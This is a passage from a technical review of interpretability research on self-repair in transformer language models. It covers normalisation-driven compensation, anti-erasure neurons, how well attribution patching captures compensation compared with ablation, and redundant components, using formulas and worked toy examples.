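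The Chinchilla experiment had found a similarly weak relation for many layers. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that removing a whole layer was too drastic, but the results for single heads were no clearer. They conclude that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

### Repair by normalisation

The Pythia models also compensated for ablated heads in their last layer. In these models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer read the same input, so no attention or MLP layer comes after a last-layer head. Only the final normalisation could have compensated for the ablation.

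Let $z$ be the final residual stream, $w$ the direction that the unembedding reads for the correct token, and $S$ the scale factor, which is proportional to the length of $z$. The logit is $z \cdot w / S$. Ablating a last-layer head changes the stream by $\Delta h$ and the scale factor to $S'$. The change in the head's direct contribution, at the original scale, is $\Delta\text{DE} = \Delta h \cdot w / S$, so the new logit is

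$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(z + \Delta h)\cdot w}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\,\big(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\big)$$

Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Subtracting $\Delta\text{DE}$ as well leaves the self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\big(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\big)$$

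If the ablation shortens the stream, $S/S'$ is above 1, and the normalisation scales up whatever logit the other components have built. Suppose the logit is 10 and the ratio is 1.02:

| Head's contribution | Logit without it, old scale | Logit without it, new scale | Change in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.690 | −0.310 | 0.190 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10.098 | +0.098 | 0.198 |

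A 2% change in the normalisation scale restores 38% of the larger contribution and almost twice the smaller one. Removing the head that makes the smaller contribution therefore raises the token's logit, even though that head was promoting the token. Normalisation alone can thus produce the overshoot that Rushing and Nanda observed on individual tokens.

The stream usually does get shorter. Write it as $q + h$, where $h$ is the head's output and $q$ is everything else. Its squared length is

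$$|q+h|^2 = |q|^2 + 2\,q\cdot h + |h|^2$$

Setting $h$ to zero leaves a squared length of $|q|^2$, which is smaller than the original unless the head writes strongly against the rest of the stream. That is unlikely on the tokens that matter here, because a head that strongly promotes the right token probably writes in the same direction as other components that promote it, which makes $q \cdot h$ positive. Using a replacement output instead of zero adds some length back. An output from unrelated text adds more than an average output does, because different outputs partly cancel when averaged.

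Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for L11H2 (head 2 of layer 11, the last layer) in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens on which the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with one from unrelated text, 98.75% when it was replaced with an average, and 100% when it was replaced with zero. For another head in that layer, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been promoting that token. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

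How much this matters depends on the metric, because the rescaling applies to every logit. In the example with a contribution of 0.5, suppose a rival token has a logit of 8, to which the head contributes nothing. The gap between the two tokens' logits is 2.0 in the intact model. Ablation at the old scale would narrow it to 1.5, and rescaling widens it to 1.53. The normalisation restores 38% of the loss in the token's own logit but only 6% of the loss in its lead over the rival. A metric like the "Mary" minus "John" difference will show less of this kind of repair when the two logits are close.

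In their list of key findings, Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation, but their calculation gives a share of the head's direct contribution, not of the self-repair. For each token, they divided the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct contribution and clipped the ratio to between 0 and 100%. The average across tokens was around 30% in many layers. If self-repair restored 60% of a head's contribution, for example, 30% of the contribution would be half of the repair.

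Clipping makes the figure even harder to interpret. Ten tokens with 30% repair each average 30%, but so do three tokens where normalisation restores more than the whole contribution, which clipping counts as 100%, and seven where it restores nothing. Rushing and Nanda point this out. They considered the unclipped percentages too extreme to be useful, and they treat 30% as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise estimate.

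Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation accounted for much less in a different setting, at most 4.5% of the response they checked. They altered only one or two neurons, which may change the length of the residual stream less than replacing a head's whole output does.

### Anti-erasure neurons

Since normalisation doesn't explain all the repair, Rushing and Nanda also looked at the MLP layers, where the Chinchilla experiment had found erasure. They call reduced erasure anti-erasure. In their example, an early component adds $x$ to a logit, which causes a later one to add $-0.7x$. Ablating the early component also removes the later one's $-0.7x$, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and self-repair is $0.7x$.

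To find the neurons responsible, they ablated L10H11, a head just before the final MLP layer in Pythia-160M, and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired most. For each token, they picked the neuron that repaired most. On most tokens, this neuron had lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer's total effect was nearly always to raise the logit, so they would not have found this erasure by measuring only the whole layer.

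Part of this pattern may come from how the neurons were selected. Neurons whose contribution happens to start low have more room to rise, so choosing the one that rises most favours neurons with negative contributions.

They then measured how concentrated the repair is by ablating one head in each of four models and ranking the neurons in the final MLP layer by how much of the head's contribution each restored. In Llama-7B, where they ablated head L30H8, the top neuron restored at least 10% of the head's contribution in more than 40% of cases, which is a lot for one neuron out of 11,008. The top neurons in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M were mostly erasing in the intact model, but in Llama-7B this was true on average only of the top one.

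Repair by a few neurons is only part of the response. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the layer hardly change, while the other 40% change by small amounts that largely cancel. The top neurons' contributions can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's repair. In Pythia-410M, the top 1,000 of 4,096 neurons accounted for only about half of the total absolute change. Even if the changes were mostly noise, the largest of several thousand would seem important, and Rushing and Nanda didn't compare their ranking with one from a random disturbance.

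The neurons also differ between prompts. For the head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda identified the ten neurons that repaired most on each token, and no neuron was among them for more than 16% of tokens. This suggests that different neurons erase different kinds of prediction, and it helps explain why repair varies so much from one token to the next.

### Why models compensate at all

No attention head is missing when a language model runs normally, so parameters that served only to replace a missing head would be wasted. Either the parameters that compensate also help in some other way, or the compensation is a side effect.

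Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as the cause, but the Chinchilla and Pythia models, all trained without it, also compensate. It is less clear whether dropout strengthens the effect. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia too, though it was weaker than in GPT-2 Small. The two families also differ in whether they use the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. Training the same model with and without dropout would be a better test.

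McGrath and colleagues instead propose "natural dropout", a conjecture for which they offer no direct evidence. Gradient descent may occasionally break a component during training, and a network that could cope with this would then learn better. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that models don't seem to compensate for losing two basic types of head: those that attend to the previous token, and induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. This seems to count against the conjecture, because if tolerance to failure were the main benefit, we might expect the most widely useful heads to have the best backups.

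Compensation can change during training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the self-repair of head 9.9 grew steadily as researchers fine-tuned the model on indirect-object sentences, until an abrupt shift. However, self-repair measured in logits can rise because the head contributes more, even if later components restore the same fraction of that contribution. The result also fits several explanations, since fine-tuning rewards any head that helps with the task.

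Some compensation occurs without a mechanism dedicated to it. Normalisation serves other purposes, and copy suppression is useful in an intact model. McDougall and colleagues offer three speculative reasons why suppressing heads might form: to reduce overconfidence, to correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or to stop models that use the same matrix for input and output from predicting the current token again. The last reason can't fully explain these heads, because they also form in models with separate matrices. Some evidence supports the first, since removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changes GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to underconfident.

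McDougall and colleagues suggested testing the copying explanation by checking when suppressing heads appear during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traces such a head in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. At one stage of training, the models do worse than chance at avoiding a repeated name. The suppression is weak at that point and becomes strong around the time performance recovers. Replacing the head's output with its average in the finished models greatly reduced their preference for the right name:

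| Parameters | Logit difference, intact | Head replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3.790 | 1.131 |
| 410 million | 3.093 | 1.337 |
| 1 billion | 3.226 | 1.634 |

These heads are useful because they suppress a wrong answer, so they could exist even if repair had no benefit. Unlike them, head 10.7 suppresses the right answer on the John and Mary sentences.

Rushing and Nanda favour a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many components treat the residual stream as a draft of the prediction and reduce whatever error remains. Several heads can copy the name. The earliest one copies it and leaves a signal that the name has been copied. If we ablate that head, the name still needs to be copied, and a later head copies it.

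Several observations support this. The backup heads also copy names on ordinary text without any ablation, so they do more than replace ablated heads. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read, they also copied names in the indirect-object task. Some heads respond to their own output. For L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium, the researchers added the head's output back into its input and ran the model again. The head's contribution fell, and it fell further when they added three or five times the output.

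But Rushing and Nanda also found heads that contributed more when their own output was already in the stream, whereas we would expect a component that corrects a remaining error to contribute less. They add that some tasks need a sequence of specialised heads that later layers can't easily repeat, and that many heads may not work iteratively at all. The path-cutting experiment in Pythia-410M also poses a difficulty for the simplest version of the hypothesis. If backup heads read a "done" signal directly from the earlier heads, subtracting the earlier heads' output from the backup heads' input should have been enough to activate them, but it wasn't.

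Rohweder and colleagues propose that this compensation originates in the training data. Separate parts of a document often give independent evidence about the same thing, such as the document's subject. According to their theory, training leads different units of the network to specialise in different pieces of this evidence. A later nonlinear function combines the pieces with diminishing returns, so losing one unit has little effect as long as the others remain, even if their behaviour doesn't change.

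They tested this by training two identical small transformers, each on a different set of artificial sequences. In one set, a hidden variable influenced every segment of a sequence. The other set had the same surface statistics but no shared variable. Compensation was significantly stronger in the model trained on the first set. On a larger scale, a model trained on text from a hierarchical grammar compensated much as OLMo-1B does, but a model trained on text in which each word depended only on the previous few words did not.

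This is the most direct test of a cause so far, because the researchers changed the proposed cause and compensation changed with it. But they overstate the result in their theory. One of their theorems states that ablating a specialised unit doesn't lower the correct token's readout on average, which would mean complete repair. Diminishing returns alone don't imply complete repair, because a unit that adds only a little to the readout still adds something. Repair was also only partial on average for both the Chinchilla layers and the heads that Rushing and Nanda ablated.

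## Whether the gradient already contains the compensation

AtP extrapolates from a very small change in a component's activation, so its score includes compensation only if later layers compensate even for a change that small. A backup head that doesn't react to small disturbances adds nothing to the gradient, however much it would compensate after a real ablation.

### Four responses to the same ablation

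An invented example illustrates the consequence. The argument follows from the definition of a derivative, not from experiments.

Suppose we replace a component gradually, and let $t$ be the fraction of the replacement completed so far, from 0 (intact) to 1 (fully ablated). The direct effect is $-t$, so it reaches −1.0 at full ablation. Later layers add back an amount $c(t)$. The total effect is

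$$T(t) = -t + c(t)$$

AtP uses only the slope at $t = 0$:

$$\text{score} = -1 + c'(0), \qquad \text{true total} = -1 + c(1)$$

The error is $c'(0) - c(1)$, the compensation that the initial slope predicts minus the compensation that occurs. Let later layers restore 0.7 at full ablation, the average for the middle layers in the Chinchilla experiment. The true total is then −0.30 however the response develops along the way, but the score is not:

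| How later layers respond | $c(t)$ | Restored at $t = 0.5$ | AtP score | GradDrop, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | $0.7t$ | 0.35 | −0.30 | 0.36 |
| Only past a threshold | 0 until $t = 0.5$, then $1.4(t - 0.5)$ | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Steeply, then levelling off | $t - 0.3t^2$ | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| More steeply, then levelling off | $1.2t - 0.5t^2$ | 0.48 | +0.20 | 0.27 |

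When the compensating response is proportional, the gradient-based score agrees with the ablation, and both understate the component's direct contribution. For a component that directly contributes 1.0, both give −0.30, so a more accurate approximation of the ablation would not help.

When the compensation starts only past a threshold, the score equals the direct effect. This can happen if a later attention head is saturated, because its attention hardly changes until its input has changed a lot. Here the score is −1.00, which is more than three times too large as an estimate of the activation patching result. One forward pass corrects this false positive, but the score may better describe what the component does in the intact model.

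Nanda saw this advantage in AtP's errors on GPT-2 Small's backup heads. He describes the heads' responses as nonlinear functions that offset the full ablation but depart from a straight line along the way, so he expects any linear approximation to be large, though perhaps with the wrong sign. But AtP's score depends only on the slope at the starting point. If the backup heads respond in proportion to the size of the change, the score will be as small as the measured effect.

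A response can level off because it reaches a limit. For example, a neuron that lowers the answer's logit can't compensate any further once its activation has fallen to zero. In the third row of the table, later layers fully replace the first small loss, and AtP extrapolates this to the whole ablation. It scores the direct path at −1.00 and the indirect paths at +1.00, which is the cancellation that GradDrop is meant to expose. Under full ablation, the effects are −1.00 and +0.70, so most of the cancellation is real and the other 0.30 comes from extending the initial slope.

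Cancellation and compensation are therefore the same phenomenon here. The gradient's paths cancel because later layers compensate almost completely for small changes, and the component is a false negative because they compensate less fully for large ones. An initial slope above 1.0 would give the score the wrong sign. The score is less than a tenth of the true size only when the slope is between 0.97 and 1.03, so this much compensation will rarely hide a component completely. But the score is too small whenever the slope is between 0.7 and 1.3.

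The last column assumes that a single later layer does all the compensating. GradDrop can remove only what the gradient contains, so it changes nothing when that layer's response has a threshold.

These differences suggest a way to find out how a particular component's compensation behaves. Kramár and colleagues point out that direct effects are easy to compute for all components at once. We can compare a component's direct effect with its AtP score and one measured patch:

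- If the score is close to the direct effect and the patch is much smaller, the compensation appears only after a large change.
- If the score and the patch are both much smaller than the direct effect and close to each other, the compensation is roughly proportional.
- If the score is closer to zero than the patch is, or has the opposite sign, the compensation levels off.

This works only at the last token position, because components at other positions have no direct effect. It also treats every indirect effect as compensation, although later layers may also use the component's output to promote the answer.

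### A scale for partial ablations

Most studies of self-repair measure only the intact and ablated models, so they can't distinguish the four rows of the table. Ahmad and colleagues took measurements at steps between the two.

In their true-or-false task, each statement $x$ has a partner $x'$ that differs only in the fact it asserts. They alter the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict, which they call the core. If a core neuron's activation is $a(x)$ on the statement and $a(x')$ on the partner, the midpoint and the contrast are

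$$m = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

Setting the neuron to any value $v$ then amounts to a dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, and −1 gives it its value on the partner statement. A dose of 0 puts it at the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes the two statements. The researchers also tried doses down to −7, which moves the neuron far beyond its value on either statement.

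Ordinary ablations apply doses that nobody chose. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so that $m = 4$. Setting it to zero is a dose of −4 on the true statement, whereas a full swap is a dose of −1. On the false statement, setting it to zero is a dose of +4, which exaggerates the neuron's usual signal instead of removing it. Replacing the activation with its average over a balanced dataset comes close to a dose of 0, but the dose can still be large for pairs with a small contrast.

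To measure what a later unit does at each dose, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another. The unit, $r$, is a neuron or another single direction in the weights. They proceed in three steps:

1. Set the core to dose $\lambda$ on the statement and record the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the tokens for the right verdict minus the average for the wrong one.
2. Run the partner statement with its own core set to the same dose, and record the activation of $r$ there. The two cores are now equally far from the midpoint, on opposite sides.
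3. Return to the statement, keep the core at dose $\lambda$, give $r$ the activation recorded on the partner, and see how far the margin falls.

The fall is the unit's contribution at that dose, $E_r(\lambda)$. Both margins come from a model with the same altered core, so the damage that the altered core does by itself cancels out. The measure is a total effect, so it includes what $r$ does through the layers after it, unlike the direct readout in most earlier work.

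The proposed law is a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The intercept is what the unit contributes from information that doesn't come through the core, and the slope is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative slope opposes the core and is called a counterweight, while one with a positive slope passes the core's signal on and is called a relay.

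If this law holds, the slope at the normal dose exactly predicts how a counterweight responds to a full swap. The gradient then already contains the compensation, as in the first row of the table above.

The law can also explain units that seem to switch on under ablation. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral has an intercept of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093. It contributes 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 at dose 0, so an ordinary ablation would make it look like a backup neuron. According to the fitted line, the neuron already responds to the core in the intact model, but its two terms nearly cancel there.

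### How well the lines fit

The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. Of the 81 later units, 68 responded reliably to the core, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

The researchers fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance at the new doses. They would usually have fitted less well if the response had a sharp threshold or levelled off strongly.

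Other evidence also suggests that the coupling exists before any ablation. Many counterweights already oppose the verdict in the intact model, and the models show the same response before instruction tuning. The size of a unit's slope correlates with how closely the weights it uses to read the residual stream match the direction that the core writes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). This match is computed from the weights alone, but it predicts the unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope.

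The lines are not perfectly straight. A quadratic curve through the same three doses predicted the new measurements with about a sixth of the straight line's squared error, relative to measurement noise. The curvature was small, and allowing for it changed the slopes by less than their standard errors. But the new doses lie between the fitted ones, so almost any smooth curve would have predicted them reasonably well. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't single out a straight line.

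AtP takes its slope at the normal dose, which is the end of the line, so the fit matters most there. When the researchers left out that dose and predicted it from the other four, the median error was 18% of a unit's range, compared with 8 or 9% for the doses in the middle. Some of this is unavoidable, since it is harder to predict beyond the fitted points than between them. The researchers measured all their effects by rerunning the model, so we don't have gradients to compare with the lines.

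The comparison with a mirrored partner can also hide a bend. Imagine a neuron that pushes toward "true" when the core leans toward "false", and is silent otherwise:

| Dose | Neuron on the true statement | Neuron on the false partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| +½ | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −½ | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The contribution $E_r$ depends on the difference, which is exactly linear. On the true statement, the neuron doesn't respond until the core passes the midpoint, so a gradient taken before that point would predict no response to a full swap, but the actual response is 1. On the false partner, the gradient would predict a fall of 2, but the actual fall is 1. A unit can therefore obey the law exactly while AtP gets its response wrong on every prompt.

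A threshold further from the midpoint would be easier to detect. If the same neuron stayed silent until the core was halfway from the midpoint to its usual "false" value, the line would differ from the new measurements by 25% of the range. The median difference in the experiment was 9%. The data are therefore evidence against most thresholds, but not against one near the midpoint.

Past a full swap, the responses level off, and only ten of the 68 units stayed on their lines. An ablation in this region, like the zero ablation at dose −4, will usually produce less compensation than the gradient predicts. Overestimating compensation in this way makes gradient-based scores too small or gives them the wrong sign.

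The paper's broader claim is that self-repair in general is an existing coupling that ablation reveals. The evidence is narrower, because it comes from one task and from units selected for their readable vocabulary, a choice that would exclude any component that restores the verdict in a less readable way. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues highlight in the instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models also restored only about 6 to 11% of the margin that the swap removed. The law may describe these units well but leave much of a model's compensation unexplained.

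In the three models with two core neurons, altering both neurons at low doses moved the later units by more than the sum of the responses to altering each one alone, because either neuron can carry part of the signal when the other can't. A gradient adds up separate effects, so it would not include this excess.

### The test on GPT-2's attention heads

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the John and Mary sentences in GPT-2 Small, where other researchers had already chosen the components. They swapped name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 together, in steps, on 300 prompt pairs and measured ten heads in the two layers above.

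Seven of the ten heads followed the line, all with negative slopes, meaning they contributed more to the right name as the name movers' signal weakened. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, had the steepest slope, at −0.886, seven times that of the next head. Two of the known backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, hardly responded.

These results seem less vulnerable to the mirroring problem, because the comparison value apparently comes from the unmodified partner prompt. With the mirrored comparison, all ten heads had reliable slopes, but the lines predicted the new doses less well.

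For the tenth head, 11.10, the gradient gets the direction of the change wrong. The head's contribution fell as the dose dropped from +1 to about +0.2, then rose as the dose dropped further. Extrapolating from the slope of the fitted curve at the normal dose gives a fall of about 0.59 for a full swap, but on the curve itself the contribution rises by 0.14.

The curve arises because head 11.10 responds to the name movers largely through head 10.7, which itself changes during the swap. Giving 10.7 its swapped activation as well made the response of 11.10 a straight line with a slope of −0.27, almost four times as steep as before. A compensating head may therefore respond linearly to one input but follow a curve overall, because another compensating head lies between it and the ablated component.

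For most of the circuit, though, the lines suggest that AtP would include the compensation and give the name movers small scores, much as ablation does. Nanda expected the opposite, but his experiments differ in two ways that could matter. He patched clean activations into the corrupted run, so his gradients were taken on the corrupted run, and he patched single heads. The choice of replacement also matters, because the lines apply only in the range between normal and fully swapped. Replacing a head's output with its average takes 40% of prompt pairs outside that range for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9.

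### Two estimates of repair by normalisation

Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether the final normalisation could explain the responses of their counterweights, by scaling up what remains of a shortened stream. If normalisation were the only thing that changed, a unit's contribution would go from $E^0$ to $gE^0$, where $g$ is the size of the stream before the intervention divided by its size after. The response due to normalisation would be

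$$(g-1)\,E^0$$

For a neuron in Qwen that contributed −2.86 in the intact model, $g$ was 0.890 at the most extreme dose. The formula gives +0.315, which is 4.5% of the neuron's total response of +6.94. This was the largest share among the three neurons checked, each in a different model. At a full swap, the largest share was 0.6%. In half of the tabulated cases, normalisation would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction. All three neurons also switched from opposition to support, which normalisation can't cause because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign.

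Rushing and Nanda's earlier estimate was about 30%, but it measures something else:

| | Ahmad and colleagues | Rushing and Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Move one or two neurons toward, and past, their value on the opposite statement | Replace a head's output with its output on unrelated text |
| Normalisation's share is a fraction of | The change in one later unit's contribution | The ablated head's direct contribution |
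| Output | Difference between two groups of logits | Logit of the correct token |
| Summary | Maximum over the cases checked | Average over tokens, after clipping |

The estimates probably differ mainly because the interventions differ. Deleting a head's output usually shortens the residual stream. Swapping in an opposing signal can lengthen it, as happened on true statements in Gemma and Qwen at the larger doses. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result does not carry over to deletion, for which they would still hold the normalisation factor fixed. The choice of which model output to measure also contributes, since rescaling affects a difference between logits less than a single large logit. Both estimates can be right, but neither gives normalisation's share of self-repair in general.

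### Freezing the normalisation factor

An ordinary backward pass includes this kind of compensation. Let $z$ be the final residual stream and $h$ the part that an ablation removes. If we ignore constants, the logit is $z \cdot w / |z|$, where $w$ is the direction that the unembedding reads for the token. Differentiating it gives an AtP score of

$$\text{score} = -\frac{h\cdot w}{|z|} + \frac{z\cdot h}{|z|^2}\;\text{logit}$$

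The first term is the lost direct contribution. The second is the repair we would expect if the stream kept shortening at its initial rate.

Nanda suggests treating the normalisation factor as a constant in the backward pass, for example by blocking the gradient through it. The forward pass stays the same, but the second term disappears from the score.

Suppose the logit is 10 and $h$ is a tenth as long as $z$, with $z \cdot h = 0.02\,|z|^2$. Removing $h$ scales up the rest by about 1.5%. Two last-layer heads that fit this description, but contribute different amounts to the logit, would have these effects:

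| | Head contributing 0.5 | Head contributing 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured change in logit | −0.354 | +0.052 |
| Ordinary AtP score | −0.300 | +0.100 |
| Score with the factor frozen | −0.500 | −0.100 |

The ordinary score slightly overestimates the repair, because the stream shortens less than its initial rate predicts. With the factor frozen, the score equals the head's direct contribution and correctly shows that the smaller head promotes the token, but it is a worse estimate of the ablation's effect. For a fair comparison, we would have to freeze the factor when patching too.

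A transformer normalises the input to every layer, so freezing also affects more than the final step. When removing a component reduces the norm of the residual stream, normalisation scales up everything else in the input to each later layer. Freezing all the normalisation factors removes these changes from the score too. The score still includes compensation from heads and neurons that respond to the component's output itself, so it doesn't equal the direct effect unless the component is in the last layer.

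Nanda proposed freezing for a different reason, to make AtP more accurate for large patches. Stretching the stream vector doesn't change it after normalisation, so the derivative of the normalised output along the stream's own direction is zero. A patch that replaces the entire stream can change it a lot along that direction, and the ordinary gradient omits that change.

Kramár and colleagues examine this with a toy model that only rescales a vector to length 1. If the patch replaces the vector $(1, 0)$ with $(0, 1)$, the correct output is $(0, 1)$. The frozen version predicts this exactly, while the ordinary gradient predicts $(1, 1)$. If the patch only shortens $(1, 0)$ to $(0.9, 0)$, the output should stay at $(1, 0)$. The ordinary gradient gets this right, and the frozen version is off by 0.1. In general, freezing helps when the new vector has the same length as the old one. Apart from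 unusual cases, it also helps when the angle between them is more than 60 degrees. It mostly hurts when the two vectors are close together.

They conclude that freezing is likely to help with patches of the whole residual stream but not with patches of single heads or neurons, which change the stream only slightly. They did not test this in a real model. Attribution patching on the residual stream was no more accurate in the version of GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm than in the original, which gives some reason to doubt that freezing would help.

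## Redundant components and joint ablation

A component can have a total effect of zero because another component can do the same job. In that case, even an exact measurement of the ablation shows no effect.

### Two models in which single ablations find nothing

Suppose two components, $A$ and $B$, have activations $a = b = 1$, and the output levels off at 1:

$$y = \min(1,\; a+b)$$

If we set either activation to zero, the other still brings the output to 1, but the output falls to 0 if we set both to zero. The gradient is also zero for both components, because the activations sum to 2, which is well inside the flat region.

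The other model adapts the earlier toy example of self-repair, making $B$ a silent backup with a threshold. Both components can read a value $u$ from the prompt, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, but $B$ writes it only when $A$ doesn't:

$$a = u, \qquad b = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a > \tfrac12 \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad y = a + b$$

Removing $A$ changes nothing because $B$ replaces it, and removing $B$ changes nothing because it was writing zero anyway.

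| | Levelling-off model | Silent-backup model |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of $A$ | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect of $B$ | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablating both | −1 | −1 |
| Direct effect of $A$ | 0 | −1 |
| AtP score of $A$ | 0 | −1 |
| AtP score of $B$ | 0 | 0 |

AtP finds $A$ in the silent-backup model because the slope at the clean activation leaves out a backup that reacts only to large changes. In the levelling-off model, even the direct effect is zero, because both components reach the output through the function that levels off.

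Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects such cases to an old problem in philosophy. Ablation relies on a counterfactual test of causation, which counts something as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so the test counts neither as a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the levelling-off model is an example. The silent-backup model is an example of preemption, where Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

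Mueller classifies the backup heads in GPT-2 Small and the Hydra effect as preemption. He writes that single ablations would find the primary component and miss only the backup. This is true if the backup only partly compensates for ablating the primary component, but if it compensates fully, single ablations miss both, as the table shows.

Exact overdetermination may be rare. Mueller concedes that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, and that the contributions of components with similar functions usually add up, so each component has some effect of its own. But that effect can be very small. Suppose a later neuron applies a sigmoid function to $8a + 8b - 4$. With both components active ($a = b = 1$), its output is almost exactly 1. Setting one to 0 lowers the output by 0.018, and setting both to 0 lowers it by 0.982, about 55 times as much. A researcher who keeps only components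 with effects above 0.05 would discard both.

Some redundancy is an artefact of narrow prompts. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a third neuron that predicts country names. When a question contains both kinds of term, either of the first two neurons may be enough to activate the third. Questions with only one kind of term, such as those about rivers or those about elections, would separate the two neurons' effects.

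### What a score should measure

The three main answers are a component's total effect, its role in the intact model, and its part in the effect of a set.

Kramár and colleagues judge AtP against the total effect and doubt that researchers need to search for components with a large direct effect. Direct effects are easy to compute without an approximation, and they miss every component that affects the output only through other components. The total effect is the right target for predicting the result of removing a single component. In both models above, removing $A$ or $B$ alone doesn't change the output, but someone who prunes both because each scored zero will lose the whole output.

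McGrath and colleagues are concerned instead with the intact model. In the silent-backup model, the direct effect of −1 describes $A$'s role when nothing is ablated better than the total effect of zero does. But the direct effect fails in the levelling-off model, and Janiak and colleagues found that it can also credit a head with a contribution that later heads always erase.

Cancelling effects lead to the same disagreement. Mueller retells an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Her ducking depends on the boulder, and her survival depends on her ducking. Yet her survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because she would also have lived if it had never moved. The boulder has a harmful direct effect and a protective indirect one, and they cancel. We can predict whether she lives without considering the boulder, but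 we need it to explain why she ducked. The same applies to a component with a direct effect of −1.00 and an indirect effect of +1.00.

For this reason, Mueller recommends keeping some components that affect other parts of a circuit but not its output. One way to find them is to change the metric. Earlier work on Pythia-70M had identified a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "4" after "1, 2, 3", but nothing in the circuit explained where this feature came from. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations, extracted by a separately trained network. Mueller replaced the metric, a difference between logits, with the feature's activation. The search then found features that detect single numbers. These feed features that detect lists of numbers, which feed features that detect increasing lists. The search also found features for citations in square brackets,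 which may reflect the particular prompts more than the general ability. Lowering the threshold for inclusion explains more of the circuit but also adds parts that explain little.

The remaining answer is to assign responsibility to sets of components. Philosophers who study actual causality (what caused a particular event) often ask whether the effect would depend on a candidate cause if certain other things were different. In the levelling-off model, the output depends on $A$ once $B$ is removed. The simplest version of this test would also count the silent backup as a cause, though it contributes nothing to the intact model, so more careful definitions restrict the permitted changes. Under some of these definitions, the cause in the levelling-off model is the pair, and $A$ and $B$ are each only part of it. The set must also be minimal, because removing enough components will destroy any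 behaviour. A large joint effect is therefore informative only if no smaller subset produces it.

Mueller argues that missing even a few components in a search of billions could matter, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, our picture of the model would systematically leave out certain kinds of feature.

### Interaction effects in a patching score

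Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much a component's patching score depends on the state of the rest of the model. They compare two experiments. In the clean run, they give the component its corrupted activation and record how much the metric falls. In the corrupted run, they give it its clean activation and record how much the metric rises. We can call these the removal loss and the restoration gain. Both are positive for a helpful component, so the loss is the total effect with its sign reversed. The difference between them is the interaction:

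$$\text{interaction} = \text{loss} - \text{gain} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}^{\text{component clean}} - Y_{\text{clean}}^{\text{component corrupted}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

This is the same four-term remainder as the earlier difference between the total effect and the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Here the two interacting quantities are the component's output and everything that bypasses the component, including the residual stream it adds to and, for an attention head, the other heads in its layer.

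| | Loss from removing $A$ | Gain from restoring $A$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling-off model | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Silent-backup model | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both components needed, $y = ab$ | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Restoring clean activations can reveal redundant components, where either one is enough, as in a logical OR. Only removal finds components that the output needs together, as in a logical AND.

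For smooth models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^{\mathsf T}\, \bar H\, \delta_B$$

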